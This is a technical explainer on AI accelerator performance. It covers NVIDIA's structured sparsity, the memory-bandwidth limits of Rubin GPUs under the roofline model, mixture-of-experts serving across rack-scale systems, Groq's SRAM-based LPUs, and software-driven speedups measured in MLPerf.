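Many weights in a neural network are close to zero, and a chip that skips them could do the same job with fewer multiplications. Zeros scattered at random are hard to exploit because some multipliers would sit idle while others had too much work. NVIDIA's Ampere generation of 2020 therefore introduced a fixed pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which two of every four weights must be zero. A small field records the positions of the other two, and the matrix unit processes only those, at twice the rate.

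NVIDIA's headline figures long included this doubling. For the H100, the main Hopper chip, the 16-bit peak is 989 teraflops (trillion operations per second) without sparsity and 1,979 with it, but SemiAnalysis says no one uses the sparse mode. To use it, a developer has to set half of all weights to zero in the required pattern and then retrain the model to recover the lost accuracy. If three weights in a group matter, one of them still has to be set to zero. Chu and colleagues report that the losses were worst at low precision, which developers were already using to gain speed.

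Chip designers responded to the lack of interest in sparsity. Blackwell Ultra raised dense four-bit throughput by 50% and left sparse throughput unchanged. AMD dropped structured sparsity for the 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit block-scaled formats on its MI355X, which saved silicon area.

### Rubin's sparse attention

Rubin applies the 2:4 pattern to activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it runs, so the model needs no retraining. In attention, as NVIDIA describes it, the first matrix multiplication runs in full. As the scores leave the matrix unit's memory, the hardware keeps two of every four and records their positions. Softmax then handles half as many values, and the second matrix multiplication runs in sparse mode. Its output is an ordinary dense matrix, so the rest of the model needs no change.

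The method relies on softmax exaggerating differences between scores. Suppose four scores are 8, 7, 2 and 1, and the hardware keeps the largest two. Softmax weights each score by its exponential, so the discarded pair would have received only about 0.25% of the group's total weight. If all four scores were 5, the discarded pair would have received half. The loss therefore depends on how sharply a model concentrates its attention, and it could plausibly appear in tasks that need many weak signals from a long document.

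Published accounts disagree on whether the compression loses information. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues described an engine that removes only true zeros, which would leave accuracy intact. They expected it to be used far more than the old scheme, but said many engineers doubted it would work well. By July, Ibarra and colleagues were describing a fixed pattern that discards two values in every four. They noted that NVIDIA had published no accuracy data and that dropping half the scores was "not obviously free". The later accounts fit NVIDIA's own technical description better.

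ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports accuracy results that NVIDIA presented at Hot Chips, an annual chip conference. The sparse scores stayed close to the dense ones across the benchmarks shown, including one with a large Qwen model. NVIDIA reported a speedup of about two times for the softmax and the second multiplication. It also extended the method to the feed-forward layers and said that most models need no retraining, though operators must enable the feature with a flag. The image-generation comparison used a single picture, and none of these results comes from an independent test on long documents.

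Sparsity also explains why Rubin has two peak figures. NVIDIA specifies 50 petaflops for inference, which is a sparse figure, and 35 for training, which is a dense one. The ratio of 1.43 is the speedup that would result if 60% of the arithmetic ran at the doubled rate. The advertised fivefold gain over Blackwell compares Rubin's sparse peak with a dense one, while the dense peak rose 3.5-fold. Attention alone would gain less than twofold. If its two multiplications took equal time and only the second ran sparse, together they would run 1.33 times as fast. The cloud company CoreWeave's July 2026 results for DeepSeek-R1 on Rubin do not appear to use the feature, according to Ibarra and colleagues, who found no tuned kernels for it at that point.

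## Memory, chip-to-chip links and rack-scale design

When a single Rubin GPU generates an answer for one user, its matrix units can sit idle more than 99% of the time because the memory beside the chip supplies numbers far more slowly than the units can multiply them. Better memory, faster links and different ways of dividing the work raise utilisation, though some of these methods need a lot of extra hardware.

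### The roofline model

Engineers estimate the effect of slow memory with the roofline model. *RooflineBench* (2026), a framework for testing language models on small devices, uses the standard form:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak throughput and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations a program performs for each byte it reads from memory. Attainable speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak throughput, then stays flat. It levels off at an intensity equal to peak throughput divided by memory bandwidth. For Rubin, that is 35 petaflops divided by 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s), or about 1,800 operations per byte. Below that intensity, memory bandwidth limits speed.

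A dense model with 40 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 20 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, the GPU reads all 20 gigabytes and does one multiplication and one addition with each weight. Each weight is half a byte, so the intensity is 4 operations per byte. At Rubin's 19.2 TB/s, one pass through the weights takes 1.04 milliseconds, so the user gets at most 960 tokens per second. The arithmetic for those tokens uses 0.2% of Rubin's peak. Blackwell's 8 TB/s gives a ceiling of 400 tokens per second. Rubin's ceiling is therefore 2.4 times as high, although its matrix units are 3.5 times as fast.

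NVIDIA originally rated Rubin's memory at 22 TB/s, which would have allowed 1,100 tokens per second. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) reports that the company lowered the figure in early September without announcing it. The change reduces the gain over Blackwell from the 2.8-fold NVIDIA advertised at launch to 2.4-fold.

These ceilings assume that each pass yields one token. A system with a draft module can exceed them by confirming several guessed tokens in one pass. Speed can also fall below the ceilings, because kernels rarely use the full bandwidth and the GPU has to read more than the weights. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) defines the shortest possible decode step as the combined size of the weights and key-value cache, divided by peak bandwidth.

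### Batches and the key-value cache

For every earlier token, each attention layer needs two lists of numbers, the keys and the values, which the system stores in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Each user has a separate cache, which grows in proportion to the length of the text. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that at 16 bits per number, Llama 3 70B needs 140 gigabytes for its weights and 42.9 gigabytes for the cache of one text of 128,000 tokens.

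Serving many users together raises intensity, because the GPU reads the weights once and uses them for everyone. The caches get no such saving. Suppose each user of the 40-billion-parameter model has a 5-gigabyte cache, and a Rubin GPU with 288 gigabytes of memory serves them all:

| Users | Data read per pass (GB) | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
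| 1 | 25 | 768 | 768 |
| 8 | 60 | 320 | 2,560 |
| 32 | 180 | 107 | 3,413 |
| 53 | 285 | 67 | 3,571 |

Total output more than triples from 1 user to 8, but rises only 5% from 32 to 53, while each user's speed falls by more than a third. Total output cannot exceed 3,840 tokens per second, which is 19.2 TB/s divided by 5 gigabytes. At 53 users the memory is also full. Blackwell Ultra has the same 288 gigabytes and could hold the same 53 users, but its lower bandwidth of 8 TB/s would limit each to 28 tokens per second.

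Model developers have responded by shrinking the cache. An attention layer has many parallel heads, and originally each kept its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set. Patel and Singh calculate that at 128,000 tokens the cache takes 68.7 gigabytes for Llama 2 7B, which does not share, and 17.2 gigabytes for the similarly sized Llama 3 8B, which does. In the example above, a cache a quarter of the size would raise the same chip's limit on total output from 3,840 to 15,360 tokens per second. A later method, multi-head latent attention, compresses the stored keys and values, cutting the cache about tenfold compared with the original design.

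An AI agent's cache sits idle while the agent waits for an outside tool to respond. NVIDIA (2026) describes moving such caches to the memory of the Vera processor, which holds up to 1.5 terabytes. The link between the processor and the GPU carries 1.8 TB/s in total, half in each direction, so a 5-gigabyte cache takes about 6 milliseconds to move each way.

### Memory has grown more slowly than compute

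William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1995. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) retells their argument. Suppose a processor finds 80% of its data in fast on-chip memory and fetches the other 20% from DRAM, the ordinary memory outside the chip. If a fetch takes more than five clock cycles, DRAM alone sets the running time, so faster arithmetic doesn't help. Over the 20 years the paper covers, the peak throughput of server hardware grew about 60,000-fold, while DRAM bandwidth grew 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 30-fold. By the end, a program had to do about 600 times as many operations per byte read from DRAM to keep the arithmetic units busy.

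The most recent NVIDIA generations have followed a milder version of this trend:

| | Blackwell | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin | Blackwell to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (billions) | 208 | 208 | 336 | 1.6× |
| Dense four-bit peak (petaflops) | 10 | 15 | 35 | 3.5× |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8 | 8 | 19.2 | 2.4× |
| Link bandwidth per GPU (TB/s) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.7× |
| Operations per byte at the corner | 1,250 | 1,875 | 1,820 | 1.5× |

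From Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA increased the four-bit compute rate but not memory bandwidth. Rubin then increased both by about the same factor, while memory capacity stayed at 288 gigabytes.

Most of the new bandwidth comes from HBM4, a generation of high-bandwidth memory with twice as many data connections per stack as the one before. Faster signalling raises bandwidth by a further factor of 1.2. JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, specifies 8 gigabits per second on each of a stack's 2,048 connections. Eight stacks at that speed would deliver 16.4 TB/s, so Rubin runs its memory about 17% faster than the standard. The original 22 TB/s would have required running it 34% faster.

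At the same time, NVIDIA cut the bandwidth of Rubin's NVLink, the company's link between GPUs, from 3.6 to 3 TB/s. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*, the signals were not clean enough at 56 GHz, so NVIDIA went back to 47 GHz. Even so, NVLink bandwidth per GPU has grown from 160 GB/s in 2016 to 3,000 GB/s in 2026. This 19-fold increase in ten years is well ahead of the older trend for links but behind the 32-fold increase that doubling every two years would give.

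### Seventy-two GPUs and mixture-of-experts models

Fast links let many GPUs pool their memory bandwidth, which helps mixture-of-experts models more than most. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per mixture-of-experts layer, and each token uses eight of those experts. A GPU that loads an expert's weights and applies them to only a few tokens does little arithmetic per byte loaded. NVIDIA's *Scaling Large MoE Models with Wide Expert Parallelism* describes the usual remedy of spreading the experts over more GPUs, so that each GPU holds fewer experts and runs more tokens through each one.

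For example, suppose each GPU serves 64 users. With 8 GPUs, each holds 32 of a layer's 256 experts, a pass produces 512 tokens, and an average expert processes 16 of them. With 32 GPUs, each holds 8 experts, a pass produces 2,048 tokens, and an average expert processes 64. Each GPU does the same amount of arithmetic in the larger group but reads a quarter as many expert weights. In NVIDIA's test on Blackwell racks, 32-GPU groups delivered up to 1.8 times as many tokens per GPU as 8-GPU groups, at 100 tokens per second for each user. The gain is smaller than the fourfold reduction in weights read because the GPUs must still read the caches and have more data to exchange.

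In every mixture-of-experts layer, a token's intermediate values travel to whichever GPUs hold its eight experts, and the results travel back. According to NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models*, spreading experts over more than eight Hopper-generation H200 GPUs meant sending this traffic over the slower network between servers. The Blackwell and Rubin racks connect 72 GPUs over NVLink. A Rubin GPU has 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth and 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth, so keeping the exchange inside the rack gives it almost seven times the bandwidth.

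All 72 GPUs connect through switches that can carry data from any GPU to any other in a single hop, so software doesn't have to account for which GPU holds which expert. The switches can also add partial sums from several GPUs as the data passes through. NVIDIA estimates that this cuts the traffic of such operations by up to half and speeds up work split across GPUs by up to 20%. On Rubin, the receiving GPU can also count incoming writes to detect when a transfer is complete, which avoids a separate round of synchronisation messages.

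Some experts attract far more tokens than others, and a GPU that holds several popular ones slows down the other GPUs. NVIDIA's software moves experts between GPUs to even out the load, either in advance, using past statistics, or while the system runs. Small models with few experts gain less from being spread across GPUs, because the added communication can take more time than the GPUs save on reading weights.

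### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Prefill and decode put opposite demands on the same chip. During prefill, the GPU can read a weight once and use it for every token of the prompt. In the 40-billion-parameter example, counting only the weights, a prompt of about 460 tokens reaches the corner of Rubin's roofline, beyond which the matrix units, not memory bandwidth, limit speed. During decode, each user's next token needs another pass through memory. *FengHuang* (2025), which proposes a new memory system, estimates that decode with the Qwen3 model needs about 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

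Gholami and colleagues measured a similar contrast on an Intel processor between BERT-Base, which processes a whole text at once, and GPT-2, which generates one token at a time. The two models do about the same amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer because it read far more from memory.

A GPU that handles both prefill and decode leaves expensive memory bandwidth unused during prefill and matrix units unused during decode. The phases also interfere with each other. In the example model, a prompt of 100,000 tokens requires at least 8 quadrillion operations, which would occupy a Rubin GPU for 0.23 seconds at its dense peak. A user receiving 100 tokens per second would miss 23 tokens in that time. Software can cut the prompt into slices and run them between decode steps, but each slice lengthens the step it joins.

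Many operators therefore run prefill on one group of GPUs and decode on another, with serving software routing the requests. The prefill group sends the finished cache to the decode group once per turn, and a 5-gigabyte cache takes about 22 milliseconds over one Rubin GPU's network connection. If both groups use the same chips, the split doesn't change the roofline of either phase. It does make output steadier and lets operators divide the model differently for each phase, for example by spreading the experts widely only for decode. Wccftech's *NVIDIA shatters MoE AI performance records* lists the split among several optimisations behind a tenfold speedup on Blackwell racks, so it is unclear how much the split contributed.

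The split also lets operators buy different chips for each phase. NVIDIA designed the Rubin CPX for prefill and gave it 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the memory used in graphics cards, instead of HBM. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* estimates that this cuts the cost of each gigabyte by more than half. GDDR7 has less bandwidth than HBM, though prefill would seldom use the difference. However, according to *FengHuang*, models that use fewer parameters per token are pushing prefill towards the memory limit too.

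### Groq's on-chip memory

For decode, NVIDIA has gone in the opposite direction with the Groq 3 LPU, which came out of its $20 billion deal for the start-up Groq in December 2025. The LPU keeps its data in SRAM, the fast memory that other processors use in small amounts for temporary storage. Each chip has only about 500 megabytes of it. NVIDIA lists 40,000 TB/s of SRAM bandwidth for a rack of 256 chips, or about 156 TB/s per chip, although Tom's Hardware gave about 80 TB/s. At 156 TB/s, an LPU can read its whole memory in 3.2 microseconds. A Rubin GPU has 576 times as much memory and needs 15 milliseconds to read it.

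The 20-gigabyte example model would fill at least 40 LPUs. Together they could read all its weights about 300,000 times a second, so speed would depend on coordination instead of memory bandwidth, because the chips have to combine their partial results in every layer. NVIDIA divides the time of each transfer between chips into a fixed delay before the first bit moves and the time to send the data. The fixed delay covers choosing a link, checking that sender and receiver are ready, and settling conflicts between messages that need the same link. It hardly matters when many users make the transfers large, but with only one or a few users, transfers are tiny and the delay can exceed the time saved by dividing the work.

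The LPU removes most of this delay because its compiler works out, before a model runs, what each unit on each chip will do in each clock cycle and when every piece of data will cross each link. A chip sends data as soon as the data is ready, with no request or confirmation, and the receiving chip uses it in the cycle when it arrives. Because the compiler schedules transfers in 320-byte pieces, a chip can start sending the first columns of a result while it is still computing the rest.

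Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, measured an LPX rack of 256 LPUs in one of NVIDIA's data centres. Running Gemma 4 31B, a dense 31-billion-parameter model, the rack generated a median of 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of input and 3,382 with 10,000. The longer input did not slow generation, as expected if reading the cache takes almost no time. If each pass yields one token, a pass at the higher speed takes 0.29 milliseconds. A hundred exchanges between chips, each with a fixed delay of one microsecond, would take about a third of that time.

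One Rubin GPU could not exceed about 1,240 tokens per second on the same model at four bits with one token per pass. This comparison favors the LPUs because it sets 256 of them against one GPU. Spreading the model over all 72 GPUs of a Rubin rack would raise the bandwidth ceiling 72-fold, though fixed delays would keep the real speed far lower. NVIDIA also reports the test's speed per user but not the number of users served at once, which determines the cost per token.

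Large models do not fit in one LPX rack, which holds 128 gigabytes. At four bits per weight, the weights of a 2-trillion-parameter model would fill eight racks, before any cache. NVIDIA therefore pairs LPX racks with Rubin racks and proposes several ways to divide the work. The Rubin GPUs can do the prefill and pass the cache to the LPUs, which then do all of the decode. For larger models, the GPUs can keep the caches in HBM and compute attention, while the LPUs run the feed-forward layers, which have no cache. The LPUs can also run only a small draft model while the GPUs run the full one.

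### Silicon, memory and power behind the gains

Keeping data in SRAM uses the most silicon by far. A standard SRAM cell has six transistors for each bit, so the 128 gigabytes in an LPX rack take about 6 trillion. The compute dies of 18 Rubin GPUs contain about as many, yet the rack's SRAM holds less than half as much data as one Rubin GPU's HBM. The compiler-fixed schedule is a design gain, but the bandwidth it uses comes from the SRAM's transistors.

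Rubin's memory bandwidth rose 2.4-fold while the GPU's transistor count rose 1.6-fold, and its HBM stores no more bits than Blackwell Ultra's. But the added bandwidth still needs more connections, controllers to drive them and faster signals, which use power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* relays an unofficial report that NVIDIA raised the GPU's power rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, partly to stay ahead of AMD's MI455X. HBM is also scarce, and Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage, which began in 2025, will last at least until the end of 2027.

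A count of GPU transistors leaves out the 36 NVLink switch chips in each rack, so dividing a rack's speedup by the growth in GPU transistors attributes the switches' contribution to design. Hardwareluxx lists 36 links on a Rubin GPU and 18 on Blackwell, so the higher bandwidth appears to come from more links rather than faster ones. Spreading experts over more of an installed rack's GPUs adds only communication, and NVIDIA achieved a 1.8-fold gain this way on unchanged hardware. Sharing keys and values between attention heads also needs no new hardware, but it can slightly lower the quality of the model's answers.

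Rack design can also save power. Vera Rubin power supplies store energy to absorb sudden swings in demand, and NVIDIA estimates that this lowers average power by about 10% and short peaks by about 20% compared with its earlier method. NVIDIA expects that combining this with lower-power operating points will let operators fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget. The extra GPUs raise the output of a data centre with a fixed electricity supply, but the operator has to buy them.

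## Compilers, serving software and firmware: gains on chips already installed

Between November 2025 and June 2026, NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPUs became 1.5 times as fast at training the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3, with no change to the chips. *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training* (Mujtaba, 2026) reproduces an NVIDIA slide showing a rise from 1,088 to 1,648 teraflops per GPU. These figures are the rate of arithmetic each GPU achieved during training, which is well below its peak.

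An installed chip has a fixed transistor count and a fixed peak throughput in each number format. Software can still raise output by using more of that peak, switching to a format with a higher peak, or reducing the operations needed per token. Published speedups often combine these gains with fixes to software that was slow when it launched.

### From a model's graph to kernels

A compiler starts from a graph of the model's operations and the data that passes between them. One layer might contain a matrix multiplication, a step that rescales the results and an activation function that transforms each number separately. The simplest plan runs each operation as its own kernel, which reads its input from memory and writes its output back. Operator fusion merges neighbouring operations into a single kernel, so that intermediate results stay in the chip's registers. If each of the two intermediate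 results in this example takes up 1 gigabyte, each read or write takes 0.125 milliseconds at Blackwell's memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s. Fusing the three operations avoids two writes and two reads, which saves half a millisecond without changing the arithmetic.

NVIDIA's *Leading MLPerf Training 2.1 with Full Stack Optimizations for AI*, from 2022, reports how much time individual fusions, which merge several operations into one, saved in the MLPerf training tests. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the normalisation steps between convolutions left the matrix units idle while the GPU waited for memory. NVIDIA merged half of each normalisation step into the convolution before it and half into the one after, which made training 4.2% faster at small scale. Similar fusions sped up two object-detection models by 1.5% and about 2%. For the language model BERT, a kernel that performs the whole attention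 step saved 8%. It recomputes the softmax results in the backward pass instead of storing them, because recomputing them takes less time than moving the data.

Most matrices do not fit in on-chip memory, so the compiler or the kernel's author cuts them into tiles that do. Suppose a GPU multiplies two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices of 8-bit numbers. If it fetched each number from memory every time it used that number, it would read 1.1 terabytes, which takes 137 milliseconds at 8 TB/s. The arithmetic takes only 0.22 milliseconds at Blackwell's 8-bit peak. The GPU can reuse the numbers in a tile while the tile is on the chip, so the data read falls in proportion to the tile's width. With tiles 128 numbers wide, reading takes 1.07 milliseconds, still too long to keep the matrix units busy. With tiles 1,024 wide, it takes 0.13 milliseconds, and the arithmetic limits the speed. Tile size also affects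 the order of work inside a kernel, as in the attention kernel that ran up to 1.64 times as fast after NVIDIA halved its tiles.

Libraries usually hold several kernels for the same operation, each suited to particular shapes, number formats and chips, and the compiler has to select one. A poor match can be much slower, as the user who ran a Qwen model on fallback kernels found. Rewriting a slow kernel can also help a great deal, though the effect on the whole program depends on how much of the running time the kernel took. In work for the June 2026 round of MLPerf training, NVIDIA sped up the router, a small component of mixture-of-experts models that assigns tokens to experts. It fused several of the router's kernels and moved them from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, which made them five times as fast. With some related tuning, this made the whole training run 5% faster. A fivefold speedup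 removes 80% of a kernel's time, so these kernels can have taken no more than about 6% of the run beforehand.

### Communication and batching

Training a mixture-of-experts model requires GPUs to exchange tokens all-to-all in both the forward and backward passes. This exchange adds to the running time if the GPUs wait for the data, but adds almost no time if they have other work to do meanwhile. Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library, therefore runs the forward pass of one batch alongside the backward pass of another, so that each can compute while the other communicates. By June 2026, NVIDIA had overlapped almost all of the exchange with computation, for a gain of 8%.

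Large models also train as a pipeline, in which groups of GPUs hold successive layers and the slowest group limits the speed of the whole. DeepSeek-V3 has three dense layers at the front and extra prediction work at the end, so groups with equal numbers of layers take different amounts of time. Rearranging the layers and running one of the final multiplications in 8 bits cut the imbalance to under 1% and saved 4%.

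Inference uses the same exchange between experts. In late 2025 NVIDIA removed an intermediate buffer on the receiving GPU, so data now goes directly to where the next kernel needs it. Batching saves far more. In the earlier example of a 40-billion-parameter model, a Rubin GPU produced 4.4 times as many tokens with 32 users as with one, because it read the weights once for all 32.

A larger batch reduces interactivity, the number of output tokens per second that each user receives. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* describes a benchmark from SemiAnalysis that runs every night on current software and plots throughput per GPU against interactivity. Each system has a curve, and the operator chooses a point on it. Better software moves the curve outwards, often by different amounts at different points, so a speedup figure depends on where on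 the curve it is measured.

Serving software must also spread work evenly across GPUs. If one GPU receives several long prompts while others receive short ones, the others end up waiting. For the April 2026 round of MLPerf inference, NVIDIA improved how it balanced prompts across GPUs and used a router that takes into account how much work each request would take on each group of machines.

### Measured gains on unchanged hardware

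These gains compare each system with an earlier result on the same type of GPU:

| GPU | Workload | Measure | Period | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | MLPerf training, best test | Training speed | mid-2020 to November 2022 | up to 2.5× |
| Blackwell | DeepSeek-R1 inference | Tokens per second per GPU | October 2025 to January 2026 | up to 2.8× |
| Blackwell | DeepSeek-R1 inference | Tokens per second per megawatt | October 2025 to January 2026 | 4× |
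| Blackwell Ultra | DeepSeek-R1, MLPerf server test | Tokens per second per GPU | September 2025 to April 2026 | 2.77× |
| Blackwell Ultra | DeepSeek-R1, MLPerf offline test | Tokens per second per GPU | September 2025 to April 2026 | 1.68× |
| Blackwell Ultra | Llama 3.1 405B, MLPerf server test | Tokens per second per GPU | September 2025 to April 2026 | 1.52× |
| Blackwell Ultra | Llama 3.1 405B, MLPerf offline test | Tokens per second per GPU | September 2025 to April 2026 | 1.21× |
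| Blackwell Ultra | DeepSeek-V3 training | Teraflops per GPU | November 2025 to June 2026 | 1.5× |

The A100's 2.5-fold gain, which NVIDIA measured from the chip's first MLPerf training submission, equals nearly 1.5-fold per year, slightly faster than transistor counts grow when they double every two years. However, it was the best result in the suite, and an installed chip cannot keep improving at that rate indefinitely. According to NVIDIA, the previous generation, the V100, had gained up to twofold in about a year and a half by the time the A100 debuted.

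For Blackwell, NVIDIA has published three different gains on DeepSeek-R1 over nearly the same period. The largest increase in tokens per GPU is 2.8-fold, with both versions of the software using the four-bit NVFP4 format. Mujtaba's article reports a fourfold gain in tokens per megawatt, with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. DataCenterNews relays an NVIDIA figure of up to fivefold for low-latency serving over four months. Much of the spread probably comes from measuring at different points on the trade-off between throughput and latency. When few users share a pass, each pass is short, and delays between kernels take up a larger share of it. Removing those delays helps fast, lightly loaded serving most, so an operator running large batches should expect a smaller gain than any of the three figures.

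The two MLPerf inference tests separate some of these effects. In the offline test, all requests are available from the start and software can batch them freely. In the server test, requests arrive over time and the system must keep each user's wait short. In September 2025, Blackwell Ultra produced 5,842 tokens per second per GPU offline and 2,907 in the server test, or 50% of the offline rate. By April 2026 it reached 9,821 and 8,064, or 82%. Faster kernels help both tests and may account for most of the 1.68-fold offline gain. The server result rose 2.77-fold, 1.65 times the offline gain, which suggests better scheduling under time limits. Llama 3.1 405B shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with the server result rising from 76% to 96% of the offline one. NVIDIA submitted the September server result, and its partner Nebius, a cloud company, submitted the April one.

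For training, NVIDIA published the contributions of separate changes to DeepSeek-V3:

| Change | Gain in the speed of the whole run |
|---|---|
| Fused kernels, and scheduling moved from the CPU to the GPU | over 8% |
| Faster routing of tokens to experts | 5% |
| Communication overlapped with computation | 8% |
| Better balance between pipeline stages | 4% |
| Attention inputs in 8 bits instead of 16 | no separate figure |

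The four published gains multiply to 1.27-fold. Measured performance rose from 1,298 to 1,648 teraflops per GPU over three months, which is also 1.27-fold. The match may be partly luck, since the 8-bit attention must have added something and the changes may overlap. Still, no single change explains the result, because engineers removed several delays of 4% to 8% each.

Software progress also complicates comparisons between chip generations. NVIDIA reports that Blackwell Ultra delivers about three times the training throughput of Blackwell, based on results of 1,648 and 606 teraflops, a ratio of 2.7. But the Blackwell result is older, and part of the ratio comes from software released since. Blackwell Ultra's own November 2025 result was 1.8 times the Blackwell result, and later software raised it by another factor of 1.5. Even the 1.8 may not be purely a hardware gain, because the two older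 results could reflect different software versions.

The trend continued in the later rounds of 2026. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports that Intel improved on its April results by up to 36% and attributes the gain to better software. According to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, AMD raised training performance on unchanged hardware by about 20%, and NVIDIA by 20% to 85% depending on the model, with coding agents now helping to tune the kernels. After Rubin's first MLPerf training results in November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reran three of the tests with newer software and cut the training times further.

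### Changes to the work itself

Fusion, tiling and overlapped communication leave the model's calculations essentially unchanged, but other changes raise tokens per second by altering them. The most important of these for inference is multi-token prediction, which relies on a draft module like the one in DeepSeek's models. With few users, the matrix units are mostly idle during decode, so they can check the module's guesses.

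Suppose the module predicts three tokens, and each prediction has an 80% chance of being right if the ones before it were. A pass then yields an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 2.95 tokens. The main model processes four positions in that pass, so the arithmetic per delivered token rises by about 36%, but the user receives text almost three times as fast if reading the weights is the bottleneck. Utilisation rises fourfold, though about a quarter of the arithmetic goes on wrong predictions. With large batches, the matrix units have less spare capacity, and checking predictions takes time away from generating other users' tokens.

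Benchmark rules determine whether a reported software gain includes such a technique. In April 2026, MLCommons (2026), the consortium that runs MLPerf, added an interactive DeepSeek-R1 test that permits speculative decoding, the general term for guessing and checking tokens. NVIDIA reports using multi-token prediction, among other methods, in that test, with up to three extra tokens per pass, but attributes its gains in the server and offline tests to faster kernels and better balancing. The 2.8-fold gain on Blackwell also appears to exclude multi-token prediction, because NVIDIA credits it to quicker kernel launches, better use of the matrix units and the new all-to-all code, and shows multi-token prediction separately on an eight-GPU server.

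Changing the number format also changes the work, because the chip no longer performs the same arithmetic. On the H100, an 8-bit library made BERT training 37% faster, and 29 of those percentage points came from running the linear layers' matrix multiplications in FP8. PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-Training* reports that an 8-bit format and a communication library together made DeepSeek-V3 pre-training up to 41% faster on Blackwell. The format doubles the peak rate of eligible multiplications over BF16. These gains need no new chips, but they depend on circuits already built into the chips and on training recipes that preserve accuracy.

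Some speedups come from code that doesn't run on the accelerator. The scoring step for the object-detection model RetinaNet ran on ordinary processors and had become the bottleneck in NVIDIA's largest MLPerf submission. Rewriting it made the whole run about 60% faster on 160 servers. Expanding the run to 256 servers then cut the time by a further 30%. NVIDIA reported a total speedup of 2.3 times, but only the 60% gain came on unchanged hardware.

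### Catching up on slow launch software

The largest software gains usually start from the worst baselines. JAX, an open framework for machine learning, became nearly ten times as fast at training DeepSeek-V3 on Blackwell Ultra in six months. It now delivers 1,025 teraflops per GPU, 62% of what NVIDIA's own library, Megatron Core, reaches on the same chips. JAX must have started at little more than 100 teraflops, when Megatron Core was already delivering around 1,000. TorchTitan, the PyTorch project's training framework, gained about sixfold, but Mujtaba notes that its baseline had no optimisations. Developers using these frameworks did get the speedup, but Megatron Core's 1.5-fold gain is a much better measure of progress at the frontier.

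Software also takes time to catch up with new models. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports that performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 rose up to fivefold within a month. Such a fast rise suggests that many kernels and settings were not yet suited to the model at release. New chips have similar problems. When SemiAnalysis launched InferenceMax, its engineers found bugs in both NVIDIA's and AMD's software, including faults in the new Blackwell drivers when programs started and stopped in quick succession. AMD's four-bit kernels were noticeably weak, and its default settings left users with too many parameters to tune.

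Gains are much smaller for a mature model on a mature chip. Lambda, a cloud company, measured improvements of up to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B over six months on the same eight-GPU Blackwell server. The model is small and dense, and engineers had already had plenty of time to tune software for it.

The 2.8-fold gain on DeepSeek-R1 probably combines real improvement with some catching up, since Blackwell's rack-scale system was still fairly new in October 2025. According to Mujtaba, NVIDIA made 38 major optimisations for Blackwell after testing more than 250,000 simulated configurations, which took 1.4 million GPU-hours, or about three months' work for 640 GPUs. More than 90% of the optimisations apply to other models, so later models should start from a better position and have less to gain. However, DeepSeek V4's first month shows that a new architecture can still leave a lot to fix.

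### The utilisation ceiling

Better use of the same peak has a hard limit:

largest possible gain from utilisation = 1 ÷ present utilisation

A workload that runs at 25% of peak can speed up at most fourfold. Making it 1.5 times as fast raises utilisation to 37.5% and leaves room for at most a further 2.7-fold gain. A tenfold gain is possible only if the workload starts at 10% of peak or lower. JAX started at about 100 teraflops, or about 2% of Blackwell Ultra's 8-bit peak of 5 petaflops.

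Megatron Core's 1,648 teraflops are 33% of the same 8-bit peak, up from 22% in November 2025. Perfect utilisation would allow another threefold gain if all the arithmetic ran in 8 bits. But parts of the run use 16-bit numbers, for which the peak is 2.5 petaflops, and utilisation is already 66% of that. The limit on further gains is therefore between 1.5-fold and threefold. Programs never reach it, because some steps wait for memory or for other GPUs.

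A chip has a higher peak in a shorter format. On Blackwell Ultra, the 4-bit peak is three times the 8-bit peak. A program that became twice as fast by moving from 8 to 4 bits would therefore show lower utilisation, falling from 33% to 22%, for example. Utilisation figures are comparable only within one format.

Inference usually has a lower performance limit. In the roofline model, Blackwell Ultra needs 1,875 operations per byte of memory traffic to reach its four-bit peak. A decode workload with a quarter of that intensity can use at most 25% of the peak, however good its kernels are. If it already runs at 20%, better kernels can make it at most 25% faster. Further gains require more operations per byte, through larger batches, spreading experts across more GPUs or multi-token prediction.

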